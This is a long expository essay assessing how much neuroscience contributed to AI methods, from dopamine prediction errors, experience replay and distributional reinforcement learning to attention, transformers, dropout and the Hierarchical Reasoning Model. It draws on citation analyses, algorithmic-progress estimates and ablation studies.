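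Later experiments strengthened the theory. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, found that the neurons tracked the prediction error while monkeys were still learning what new pictures meant. In 2013 another team used flashes of light to activate dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue when blocking would normally have prevented it. This is strong evidence that dopamine drives learning, but it does not establish that the signal is specifically a temporal-difference error. Some researchers think it is a simpler kind of prediction error, partly because temporal-difference learning can pass value back through a long chain of cues, while animals rarely learn through more than two links.

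### Experience replay

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published an agent called DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Mnih and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used the same convolutional network and the same settings for every game. On 29 of the games, DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score. Its network estimated Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and training reduced the size of the error

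δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where "max" selects the most valuable next action, a′. This is the temporal-difference error applied to actions, in a version that Chris Watkins developed in 1989 by combining it with Bellman's mathematics.

A network that trains on video frames in the order they arrive learns badly, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and new experience overwrites what it learned earlier. DQN therefore stored its most recent million frames of experience and trained on small random samples from them. When the team removed this technique, called experience replay, scores in shorter training runs fell from 317 to 10 on Breakout and from 1,089 to 373 on Space Invaders.

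Mnih and colleagues called DQN's experience replay "biologically inspired". When a rat rests after exploring a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, repeat firing patterns from the exploration. Hassabis and colleagues credit DQN's replay to theories of how memory systems in the brain work together. Demis Hassabis had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist before he helped create DQN, so this account is partly first-hand.

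The algorithm, however, was more than 20 years old and came from engineering. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described experience replay under that name in 1992. Lin's agents looked for food and avoided enemies in a simulated world. They saved their experiences and fed them to the learning algorithm repeatedly, because experience is hard to get by trial and error and using it only once wastes it. The best-known early recordings of replay in sleeping rats came two years later, in 1994. DeepMind's 2013 paper on an early version of DQN cited Lin for the technique.

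DQN also left out most of what makes replay in the hippocampus distinctive. Cells in a rat's hippocampus often replay a route in order, forwards or backwards, and much faster than the rat ran it, while DQN picked its memories at random. The hippocampus was at most a loose inspiration. Knowing about it may have made the team more confident that replay would work, but an engineer could have learned the same method from reading Lin.

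### Distributional reinforcement learning

If an action yields a reward of either 0 or 10 with equal probability, ordinary reinforcement learning values it at 5, the average, even though that reward never occurs. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each outcome is. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, changed DQN to estimate, for each action, the probabilities of 51 possible totals of future reward, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. They chose settings on five Atari games and tested the agent on 52 more. Across all 57, its median score was 178% of human level, compared with 79% for DQN.

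The new agent still chose the action with the highest average, so its better results did not come from being more careful about risk. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that it learned better because it kept "losing" and "surviving" separate instead of averaging them into an outcome that could not occur. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that the method helped but found little theory to explain why. Most of the evidence came from deep networks, so it was unclear whether simpler systems would benefit.

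The link to the brain came in 2020, when DeepMind and a Harvard laboratory analysed recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. A group of neurons could represent a range of outcomes if some reacted more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. For example, one neuron's prediction might move three times as far after a good surprise as after a bad surprise of the same size. If rewards are 0 or 10 with equal probability, that prediction settles at 7.5, where an upward push of 3 × 2.5 balances a downward push of 1 × 7.5. The prediction of a neuron with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the two predictions give information about the spread of rewards that the average, 5, does not.

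The mouse neurons fitted this pattern. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they responded positively and in how heavily they weighted good and bad surprises, and these two differences were correlated. The researchers could reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' activity. The results did not explain how the neurons came to differ. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported similar coding in a region of the monkey cortex, although it did not account for all the variety among the cells there. *Learning to Play* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis that brains represent rewards in this way.

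DeepMind (2020) presented the finding as a case of computer science explaining the brain, and the algorithm did come first, in 2017. Neuroscience's counterfactual contribution to the algorithm was therefore close to zero. The case also supports Gershman's view that researchers find the kinds of structure they already have concepts for. In 2016, a team from the same Harvard laboratory had reported that dopamine neurons in one part of the mouse midbrain all responded in much the same way. Researchers found the systematic differences after the algorithm gave them a reason to look.

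### What remains in the training of language models

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, the model writes an answer and a program or another model scores it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the law of effect applied to text. A common form of the update is

w ← w + α(R − b) · ∂ log p/∂w

Here w is a weight, R is the score, and p is the probability the model gave to its own answer. The baseline b is the expected score. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below it.

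Developers calculate b in different ways. Proximal policy optimization, the method behind the first widely used chatbots, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward at each point in the answer. It then combines temporal-difference errors along the answer to calculate how much credit each word gets. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the critic for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. R1's training program samples a group of answers to the same question, uses their average score as the baseline, and gives every word in an answer the same credit. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before the program adjusts for how widely the scores vary.

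R1's error is the reward minus the expected reward, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, although the expectation comes from a fresh sample instead of a learned prediction. The error omits the term γV(s′), so no prediction moves back from the end of the answer to the beginning. One of the best-documented ways to train a reasoning model therefore lacks the central idea of temporal-difference learning. DeepSeek still used this method, with modifications, for its V3.2 model in December 2025.

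In 2025, however, the Chinese company ByteDance published VAPO, a method that brought the critic back. A model trained with VAPO scored 60% on a mathematics competition, compared with 50% for the same underlying model trained with DAPO, which has no critic. VAPO included several other changes, so the critic may not account for all of the improvement. The leading American companies don't publish enough about their 2026 models to show whether they use critics.

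Experience replay now has a smaller role. Most published methods for language models train on newly generated answers and discard them after a few updates, although some, such as ExGRPO (2025), save useful attempts and train on them again. Distributional methods are even rarer in published work on these models.

The update rule above has its own link to ideas about neurons. In the 1980s Barto and colleagues, influenced by Klopf, built networks of neuron-like units that all received the same reward and learned by trial and error. According to Sutton and Barto, Ronald Williams analysed and broadened this class of learning rules in 1992. The result, REINFORCE, is the basis of the update that language models use. But specialists in computer simulation had derived the same kind of gradient estimate in the 1980s for problems such as queues, so engineers would probably have found the rule without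 Klopf's ideas.

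## Attention, memory and the transformer

Nearly all the language models that companies train with these methods are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's central operation is self-attention. The engineers who developed it mostly gave reasons other than research on how people and animals attend to things, although the name suggests a debt to that research.

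### How self-attention works

A transformer stores each word of a text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Self-attention updates each vector with information from the other words. In "The dog slept because it was tired", for example, the vector for "it" should take in information from "dog".

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described the calculation in terms of queries, keys and values. The program multiplies each word's vector by three separate grids of learned weights, which gives the word one of each. Roughly, the query describes what information the word needs, the key describes what information it has, and the value is what it passes on. To update "it", the program takes four steps:

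1. Multiply the query for "it" by each word's key, entry by entry, and add up the products. The total is high if the query and the key match.
2. Divide each total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is the word's score.
3. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(scoreᵢ).
4. Multiply each word's value by its weight and add up the results.

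Suppose there are only two words to consider, each key has four entries, and the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Total | Score (total ÷ 2) | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| slept | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

If the value of "dog" is (10, 0) and the value of "slept" is (0, 10), the result is (8.8, 1.2), which comes mostly from "dog".

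Without the division in step 2, the weights would have been 0.98 and 0.02. Totals tend to grow with the length of the keys, d. If the entries are random with a variance of 1, a typical total is about √d in size, or 8 for the 64-entry keys that Vaswani and colleagues used. They suspected that large totals make softmax nearly all-or-nothing, which leaves gradient descent with almost no slope to follow.

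The 2017 model ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own learned weights. The team also tested other numbers of heads with the same amount of computation. With a single head, the model scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The four steps don't account for word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each vector to mark the word's position.

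### Models that take glimpses

The clearest biological influence on attention in AI is in computer vision. Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so people take in a scene through a series of fixations. Larochelle and Hinton gave a program the same strategy in their 2010 paper *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine*. They compared most computer vision systems of the time, which processed the whole image at one resolution, to insects with immovable compound eyes. They reasoned that if a brain with billions of neurons saves processing by moving its gaze, a program with a few thousand should benefit even more.

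In one test, their program viewed handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels through an artificial retina. The retina copied 38 pixels around the fixation point exactly and averaged the surrounding area into 60 hexagons, so each glimpse contained 98 numbers, compared with 784 in the full image. In other tests, a second component learned to choose the next fixation point by predicting how much each position would help identify the image. The program did at least as well as one trained on whole images.

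DeepMind developed the idea further in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014), which cites research on human eye movements as an inspiration. The researchers also wanted to reduce computation, which in a convolutional network grows in proportion to the number of pixels. On digits placed at random positions in a larger image, their model had an error rate of 1.86% after six glimpses, compared with 2.31% for a small convolutional network.

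Hassabis and colleagues credit both glimpse models to research on attention in the brain, and the inventors' statements support this. The inspiration is well documented but loose, since the models took their strategy from eyes and used training methods from machine learning.

A glimpse model uses what engineers call hard attention, picking one location and ignoring the rest. Backpropagation can't train that choice directly, because picking a single location keeps the loss from varying smoothly with the weights. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained it by trial and error with REINFORCE. Self-attention is soft, meaning that every word gets some weight, so backpropagation works throughout. But it has to compare every word with every other, which gives up the saving in computation that made glimpses attractive. Research on hard attention continues separately. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision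 for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) presents a new glimpse model and describes soft attention masks as modelling the results of human visual attention more than the procedure.

### Soft alignment for translation

The transformer grew out of work on machine translation. In 2014 the newest translation programs used two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The first network compressed the original sentence into a vector of fixed length, and the second wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2014).

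The translation program kept a vector for each word of the original sentence. Before it wrote each new word, a small network scored how relevant each vector was, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the program took the weighted average of the vectors. Self-attention uses nearly the same steps. The main difference is that the program's query came from the translation in progress, while the keys and values came from the original sentence.

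The change raised the BLEU score for English to French from 17.8 to 26.8 among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the new design scored 21.5, beating the older design trained on sentences of up to 50. In one long test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the older design translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French as "based on his state of health", while the new one translated the phrase correctly.

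Bahdanau and colleagues did not cite any neuroscience or either of the glimpse models. The closest precedent they named was Alex Graves's 2013 handwriting generator, which moved a similar set of weights along the text, but only forwards. Translation also requires jumping backwards, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne".

Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* collects later accounts by two of the inventors. Dzmitry Bahdanau began with two cursors moving through the two sentences, an idea from another of Graves's models. He then thought of letting the network learn where to put the cursor, partly because he remembered how his gaze moved back and forth during translation exercises at school. Yoshua Bengio, who suggested the word "attention" and had supervised Larochelle's doctorate, said the group knew of Larochelle and Hinton's model. But he said his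 own insight came from how people translate, concentrating on a few words at a time instead of memorising a whole book and then rewriting it.

The link between eye movements and the translation program was therefore personal and weak. Bahdanau says that earlier cognitive science papers did not influence the work. Hassabis and colleagues, by contrast, list the program among the systems inspired by the idea that attention can select from memory, an idea they describe as a recent focus of neuroscience. They define neuroscience broadly, to include psychology and the study of behaviour, but even under that definition, noticing where one looks during a school exercise is not a research finding.

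Neuroscience probably made little counterfactual difference to this step. Graves had come close a year earlier. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a network that rewrote some of its own weights as it processed a sequence, and researchers showed in 2021 that this is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of self-attention. His design is not known to have influenced the 2014 program, so it is further evidence that engineers could find the method without the biology. Bahdanau thinks the idea was inevitable once graphics processors were fast enough.

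### Why the transformer dropped recurrence

Vaswani and colleagues kept attention and removed the recurrent networks. Their reasons were the amount of computation in each layer, how much of the work can run in parallel, and the distance that signals have to travel between words. A recurrent network needs 50 consecutive steps for 50 words, and information from the first word passes through all of them before it reaches the last. Self-attention connects every pair of words in one step, which suits graphics processors because they do many calculations at once.

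The amount of computation per layer depends on the length of the text, n, and the size of the vectors, D. It grows as n²D for self-attention and as nD² for a recurrent network. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, n²D is about 1.3 million and nD² is about 13 million, so self-attention needs about a tenth as much computation. With 5,000 words, it needs about ten times as much.

The larger version of the transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier system. Vaswani and colleagues did not mention brains, and none of the 40 works they cited is about neuroscience. The reasons they gave for the design concerned computer hardware and training, and they took the word "attention" from earlier translation research.

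### Are transformers like brains?

A design with no documented origin in neuroscience could still resemble a brain. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a 2025 US National Science Foundation workshop, Fellous and colleagues call transformer attention "in essence akin to cortical processes". Their example is contextual modulation, in which the response of a cell in the visual cortex to a stimulus depends on what surrounds that stimulus. Self-attention likewise changes a word's vector according to the words around it.

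The Transmitter's essay on AI's divergence from neuroscience calls transformers "un-brain-like" because they have no recurrent connections and no internal activity that unfolds over time. A transformer keeps earlier words available by adding them to its input, whereas a brain holds recent information partly in its ongoing activity. Cognitive neuroscientists also usually define attention more narrowly, as the selective adjustment of processing according to expectations or deliberate control. The essay also argues that a transformer's attention would be awkward to build from neurons. Most operations in a neural network multiply activity by stored weights, but attention multiplies a query by a key, and both are activity.

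The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Fellous and colleagues accept that transformer attention is a rather abstract version of the cortical process, and they list its lack of feedback and of any lasting internal state among the differences. They argue that the two processes achieve similar things, while The Transmitter's essay shows that the mechanisms differ. That difference counts against direct transfer, but it can't rule out loose inspiration, and the inventors' accounts are better evidence on that question.

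*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) gives some support to the sceptics. The researchers added feedback and a recurrent memory to a vision transformer to reproduce the way primates attend. These additions would have been unnecessary if ordinary self-attention already worked that way.

### Resemblances found afterwards

Other researchers have linked transformers to models of memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and, when given part of one, settles into the closest complete pattern. This is called content-addressable memory because the content itself serves as the address. Hassabis and colleagues describe attention over stored information as a new way to do this, and say the concept came to AI from neuroscience.

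In 2020 a group including Sepp Hochreiter showed that a modern version of Hopfield's network performs the same calculation as transformer attention. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the network's current state is q, one step of recall gives

new state = Σⱼ weightⱼ xⱼ, where the weights are the softmax of β(q · xⱼ)

With β = 1/√d, this is the attention formula, with the stored patterns as both keys and values. But Hopfield's 1982 network had no softmax, and its units had only two states. The match depends on later changes to the network, including a new formula for its energy, the quantity that falls as the network settles.

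A year later, James Whittington and colleagues found a similar correspondence with an existing model of the hippocampus. They changed a transformer so that it updated its representation of position with each step through an environment. The altered transformer closely matched the hippocampal model, and some of its units developed firing patterns like those of cells that help rats navigate.

These results may help neuroscientists understand memory, but they are weak evidence that neuroscience contributed to the transformer. Both came after 2017, and both required researchers to alter one side of the comparison until it fitted. Neither Bahdanau and colleagues nor Vaswani and colleagues cited Hopfield. The closest work either team cited was a 1997 paper on translation with associative memories, which Bahdanau and colleagues listed only as one of several earlier neural approaches. A weighted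 average based on similarity is such a general operation that researchers were likely to find it in some model of the brain. If engineers now use the Hopfield account to design a better memory, neuroscience will deserve some credit for that memory, but not for attention.

### Dropout, LSTM and elastic weight consolidation

Reviews often credit neuroscience with other standard methods, and the inventors' papers support some of these claims much better than others.

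Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. After training, it uses all the units and halves their outgoing weights to compensate. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reported that dropout cut a network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4% in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

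Hassabis and colleagues write that the random firing of neurons motivated dropout, while The Transmitter's essay traces it to a different phenomenon, synaptic failure, in which a synapse doesn't pass on a signal. The main text of Hinton and colleagues' 2012 paper mentions neither as a motive. They wanted to stop units from relying on particular other units, and to get the benefit of averaging many networks without training each one separately. The paper closes with an "intriguing similarity" between dropout and a theory that sex evolved because it breaks up sets of genes that work only in combination. Two years later, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented that theory as a motivation for the method. Noisy neurons may also have influenced the inventors, but the published record points to evolutionary biology.

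Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. When an ordinary recurrent network learns from a long sequence, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by some factor at every step back in time. If that factor is 0.5, less than a millionth of the signal remains after 20 steps. LSTM uses gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1, to protect stored information. Bahdanau and colleagues used a simpler relative of LSTM, whose update is

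new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

When the gate z is 0.01, the network keeps 99% of the old state at each step, so about 82% of it remains after 20 steps. The error signal can travel back along the same path with a similar loss. Hochreiter had analysed fading signals in his 1991 thesis, and the 1997 paper presented LSTM as a solution.

Hassabis and colleagues claim only "close parallels" between LSTM and earlier recurrent networks that neuroscience had inspired. That description is fair, although neuroscience may still have influenced LSTM indirectly, since LSTM improved on a type of network with roots in brain research. LSTM's gates, however, came from the mathematics of training. According to The Transmitter's essay, such operations are easy on a digital computer and lack clear parallels in neural circuits.

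The claim for elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects a network's important weights while it learns a new task, is the best supported of the three. Hassabis, one of the method's inventors, and his colleagues call it a parallel at one point in their review, but elsewhere they say that findings about synapses inspired it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the same account in the introduction to the original 2017 paper, where they describe how synapses strengthen and persist when mice learn a skill and present the algorithm as an artificial counterpart.

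The findings in mice gave a reason to protect individual connections, but the formula for how strongly to protect each one came from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs from evidence. Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated what the network had learned from task A as its starting belief about the weights for task B. Approximating that belief with a bell curve for each weight produces a penalty for changing the weight. The curve is narrower, and the penalty stronger, for weights that task A determines more precisely. The inspiration from neuroscience was loose, and someone who started from the statistics could have reached the same penalty.

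Even when neuroscience is documented as the inspiration for a method, it may not explain why the method works. In the 2026 essay *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, Bavaresco argues that success usually depends on long debugging and many small design choices, which are hard to separate from the original idea. Bavaresco also points out that researchers rarely publish brain-inspired ideas that fail, so a list of famous successes makes neuroscience look like a more reliable source of AI methods than it is.

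## How large the contribution is when it is measured

Researchers can judge how much neuroscience has contributed to AI as a whole from the papers that AI researchers cite, estimates of which inventions made training more efficient, and experiments that remove the brain-inspired part of a system. This evidence suggests that neuroscience has contributed little to AI's recent progress. It is a much weaker guide to older contributions, which all three methods tend to miss.

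### What AI papers cite

A citation analysis assigns each paper in a large set to a field and counts the references from one field to another. If an AI paper cites a neuroscience paper, an idea may have passed from neuroscience to AI, and if a neuroscience paper cites an AI paper, an idea or tool probably went the other way.

Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, analyzed what neuroscience and AI take from each other in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026). Duarte concludes that the link is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles.

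If AI mostly draws on classical concepts, this year's brain research is unlikely to appear in this year's AI papers. Citation counts can't distinguish between two possible explanations for this reliance on older concepts. One is that findings take a long time to become useful. For example, 21 years passed between the first recordings from the cat's visual cortex and the neocognitron. The other is that AI researchers learn a few ideas about brains as students and rarely look for new ones.

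*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Microsoft Academic Graph database to trace what AI papers have cited since 1950. Early papers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The paper also notes a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". A New Savanna blog post, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), interprets the paper's chart as showing that citations to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990. During the last decade of that decline, Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which began as a model of animal conditioning. A field can therefore cite psychology less even while a few of its researchers are getting something important from it.

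Neuroscience is hard to isolate in these data. The database's broadest categories include biology, medicine and psychology, but neuroscience is one level below them, so a fall in citations to psychology doesn't show that citations to neuroscience also fell.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, and found that AI increasingly relied on outside disciplines. AI could still be drawing less on brain research, even though this finding seems to contradict the picture of a field turning inwards. A paper that applies AI to medical scans, for example, will cite medical research without taking any idea about intelligence from it.

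The result also depends on whether one measures the number of neuroscience-inspired AI papers or their share of all AI papers. According to a commentary on Duarte's analysis, also in The Transmitter, the rising number is a substantial footprint. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year, and 500 of 50,000 do so some years later. The number has grown tenfold, but the share has fallen from 5% to 1%. The share is a better guide to whether a typical AI researcher uses neuroscience, but the number matters more to someone worried about a single breakthrough, since every paper is another chance of one.

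Some large studies of "AI and neuroscience" measure how much neuroscientists work with AI, rather than how much neuroscience contributes to it. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 421 neuroscience journals for AI keywords. Of 855,691 papers published between 1970 and 2019, 26,374 (3%) contained at least one, and the share reached about 10% at the end of the period. A hospital team that trained an existing network to spot Alzheimer's disease in brain scans would count, even if it contributed nothing to AI methods. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, found that AI had grown mainly alongside research on neurodegenerative diseases, and that AI methods produced in one subfield of neuroscience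 did not spread to the others.

Fontaine and colleagues also found that the fields citing the AI-related papers shifted over time from clinical and biomedical research towards mathematics, engineering and other technical subjects, so some ideas may have passed back to AI. Their data are poorly suited to testing this, because they cover only journals and AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The list of neuroscience journals also includes *Neurocomputing*, which one of the two databases behind the list classes as computer science alone, so some of the apparent citations between fields may be AI researchers citing one another.

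Citations can also overstate influence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, studied 1,006 papers on language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cited, and found that AI researchers sometimes misapply the theories they cite. Citation counts can understate influence when a finding reaches computer science through another field. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) reports that computer science articles cited the journal *Cognitive Science* 429 times, while the journal cited 75 computer science articles. Neuroscience had considerably more influence on that journal in 2004 than in 1988. If a computer scientist learned of a neuroscience finding from the journal and cited the article there, the citation would not be counted for neuroscience.

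### What made training cheaper

Studies of algorithmic progress weigh each invention by how much computation it saves, whereas a citation count gives a passing mention as much weight as a method the whole paper depends on. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a tenth of the computation, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Gains from independent methods multiply, so adding a method with a gain of 3 makes the total 30.

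The simplest approach is to fix a target and track how much computation it takes to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on photographs took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The most efficient network in their comparison was still convolutional, but so was AlexNet. The figure measures only improvements made after AlexNet, so it leaves out any gain from convolution itself, the part of the design with the best claim to come from the visual cortex.

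Language models rarely share a target so neatly, so researchers fit a curve to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of them at the research group Epoch AI, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In simplified form, their curve is

loss = E + A/(N · gᵗ)^α + B/(D · hᵗ)^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since the start. E is the loss that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The factors g and h stand for algorithmic progress. If g is 1.5, a model needs two-thirds as many weights as it would have needed a year earlier to do equally well. The fit implied that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

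This progress is measured as a residual, the improvement left after accounting for bigger models and more text. It includes better data and lucky settings, and it doesn't show who contributed what. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the gain from one invention, the transformer, and estimated it at a factor of between 3 and 46. That range is so wide that the same method is very unlikely to be able to measure the contribution of a small idea from neuroscience.

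In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 that the earlier work implied. They trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of the period, and found that these explained less than a 10-fold gain. Innovations that they had not tested, but found in other papers, added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the total gain unexplained.

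Their explanation is that some inventions save more computation as models grow. Suppose that with C units of computation, the loss above the minimum falls as C^(−0.05) for an old design and as C^(−0.06) for a new one. The old design then needs C^1.2 units to match the new one, which is C^0.2 times as much computation. That factor is 10 when C is 10⁵ and 100 when C is 10¹⁰, so a test on small models would badly underestimate the new design's advantage in large ones.

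Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the LSTM, the recurrent network that language models used before 2017, and the transformer. Most other innovations they tested saved about the same proportion at every size. When they extrapolated to large models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained. Most of the explained gain came from the change from LSTM to transformer. Another large part came from the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained on.

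None of these studies asked where the inventions came from. The inventors' own papers give some indication:

| Innovation | What it does | Documented debt to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | Connects all the words in a text directly | Very weak: little beyond the name "attention" |
| Chinchilla rule | Balances model size against the amount of training text | None: DeepMind fitted curves to more than 400 training runs |
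| Mixture of experts | Sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, which saves computation | Some: related work in 1991 drew on the brain's separate pathways for what an object is and where it is |
| Newer activation functions | Replace the simple nonlinearity in each layer | Indirect: they refine a function that researchers had defended partly on biological grounds |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the activity in a layer on a steady scale | A resemblance to the way cells in the visual cortex damp one another's responses |
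| Adam and similar optimisers | Adjust the size of the training step for each weight | None: they come from the mathematics of optimisation |

Neuroscience contributed least to the largest gains. The transformer, which produced the biggest gain, in one respect moved away from the brain, since it removed recurrent connections and brains are full of them. Some of the smaller gains have no theory behind them. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, tested several new activation functions in 2020 and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

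This accounting has gaps that matter for neuroscience. It treats everything already in use in 2012 as the baseline, so it doesn't count artificial neurons, adjustable weights or networks of many layers as gains. The estimates for language models measure how well a model predicts text, so they leave out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, where ideas from animal psychology have a better claim to credit. The size of a gain also doesn't show how much of it would have happened without the research behind it.

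A second study by Gundlach and colleagues in 2025, *The Price of Progress*, covers more of what users get. It estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold. But it did not divide that 3-fold gain among inventions, so it can't show whether any of the gain came from neuroscience.

### Taking out the brain-inspired part

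Ablation tests only whether the component that came from the brain helps. In an early example, AlexNet's inventors included a step called local response normalisation, in which strongly active units suppress their neighbours, and said that lateral inhibition in real neurons had inspired it. They reported that it cut the top-five error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the same step in a deeper network. The error rate was 10.5% with it and 10.4% without it, and they left it out of their other networks. The step may well have helped AlexNet, but an ablation result applies only to the system tested.

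The most discussed recent case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues presented its design as inspired by the brain, where higher areas of the cortex work on longer timescales than lower ones and slow rhythms coordinate faster ones. HRM likewise has a fast and a slow recurrent module. The fast module takes several steps to work on details, then the slow one updates the overall plan once, and the cycle repeats.

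HRM has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and it learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. Its best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5%. These scores were remarkable for such a small system at the time, though large general-purpose models have since far exceeded them.

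ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps hidden from the public. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize examined which parts of HRM mattered. It replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.

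A loop around the modules mattered much more. HRM produces an answer, feeds its internal state back in and tries again, up to 16 times. During training, the program corrects the weights after each attempt, a technique called deep supervision. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points. ARC Prize also found that most of HRM's ability came from training on the example grids of the same puzzles it would later be tested on. When HRM trained only on those puzzles, it still scored 31% on the public version of the test, compared with 41% when it trained on the full set.

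Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, took the simplification further in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network of two layers in place of HRM's two modules, with at most 7 million weights. She dropped the biological argument as unnecessary. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Her ablations on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles show where the improvement came from:

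| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| The same, with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| The same, with HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |

Using separate networks for fast and slow processing made the results slightly worse. The shortcut in the last row, which calculates the gradient from only the final step of each cycle, made them much worse. HRM used this shortcut to save memory. Wang and colleagues also argued that the brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity and run through it backwards, as backpropagation through many steps requires. When Jolicoeur-Martineau went back to backpropagating through a whole cycle, which brains probably don't do, the score rose by about 31 points.

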